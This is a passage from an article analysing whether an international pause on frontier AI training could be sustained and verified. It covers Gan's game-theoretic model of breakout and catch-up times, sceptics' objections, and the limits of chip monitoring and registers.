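| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Cooperation is *supportable* until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Supportable means that both countries can do better by paying for the monitoring and complying than by racing. They might still race, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the necessary monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth.

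Even if the two countries spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring from the first day, they would have only about a 49 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time. This may be enough to deter a calculating government, but it is worrying if a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

### What moves the date

Gan tried changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
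|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. In Gan's model, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe under the pause from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have more to lose from a breakout and are willing to pay for more monitoring. They would also have to verify the safety research, but Gan finds that the research still extends the pause if verifying it raises monitoring costs by less than 27 per cent.

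With cheaper monitoring, the 31.8-month date is set by the length of the pause, which Gan puts at 36 months. A follower that broke the pause after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

These dates rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they aren't forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. The cost of 27 is also invented and doesn't correspond to any number of dollars or inspectors. The model is more useful for showing whether each change moves the date earlier or later than for choosing the length of a treaty.

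The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The main example assumes that the leader's own breakout would take at least 12 months to become decisive, however much computing power the leader adds. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation can end at month 12.4. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory. Yet under Gan's numbers, if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Overtaking would then matter only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

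A higher risk of catastrophe can make a pause harder to sustain. In the game, a race carries a 40 per cent risk, but the scenario behind the model implies about 80 per cent. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so the follower has no reason to fear discovery. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, which makes the leader's threat to race more believable. With the higher figure, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

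Gan also assumes that every discovery is correct and that both sides accept it, but mistaken accusations could end a pause much sooner. Gan leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose.

Growth in computing power is the assumption governments could do most to change. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time falls only because its research capacity grows. If neither country added chips, the catch-up time would stay constant throughout the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower's capacity grows while it catches up. Better algorithms could still shorten it in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that only two, including MIRI's draft treaty, would cap chip production. A cap would be expensive, since customers would have to share the existing chips, but for a five-year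 pause it might be worth more than better inspections.

### Whether suspicion alone would end a pause

Many sceptics think verification would fail. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that nobody can inspect an AI model as they would a nuclear reactor. A government that pauses therefore gives up an advantage immediately, without knowing whether its rival has done the same. Amir writes that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection". He prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force.

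Frontier capability is hard to verify. METR's three estimates of one model's capability ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, which would give two hostile governments a lot to dispute. Mistaken suspicion can also do damage. Barnett (2026) accepts in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to verify each other's compliance if they merely think someone has probably defeated chip monitoring.

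The usual reply is that inspectors can monitor computing power even if they can't measure capability. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of computing resources separately from the results of tests on a model's capabilities. A pause on large training runs depends on the computing resources. Two governments could disagree about how dangerous a model was and still agree that 50,000 chips in a building had no electricity.

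Barnett would treat shutdown as a last resort. If nobody trusted the monitoring at a site, its owner could switch off the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm they were off. This would address the suspicion, but everyone would lose the services those chips provided.

Gan's model also suggests that a pause can hold even if each country suspects the other might cheat, as long as cheating is likely enough to fail. Amir's argument is stronger against a pause with hardly any monitoring than against one where each side has a good chance of discovering a breakout in time.

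However, switching off the chips at a declared site doesn't address the suspicion that a rival has another site, because a government can't show an inspector that there is no other cluster anywhere in the country. The reply to the sceptics therefore depends on how large a forbidden cluster has to be.

### How far chip monitoring reaches

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, making sure new chips go to those data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain workable as training needs fewer chips, because inspectors track each chip individually. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and there are far more of those to check.

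*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of a paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. The threshold could be higher if a government is hiding its chips. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, so objections from companies and governments could make enforcement harder.

That limit is much too high for MIRI's cap. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. Governments could not enforce the cap with satellites alone and would also need an almost complete register of chips.

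Better algorithms keep making the search harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips to train, an equally capable one would take 10,000 after about two years at the slowest rate, or after about seven months at the fastest. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were eventually enough.

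The best time to start a chip register is well before a pause, because every year of untracked sales adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. If governments tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would stop growing, and MIRI expects it to shrink as old chips wear out or become obsolete. Governments could start tracking now without agreeing on whether AI is dangerous or whether they will ever want to pause it.

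Chip monitoring also works much better for training models than for running them. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that had deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to a rival. MIRI's plan leaves existing models running because it assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous or could easily help someone build one that is. If that assumption is wrong by the time a pause begins, inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which are the hardest to find.
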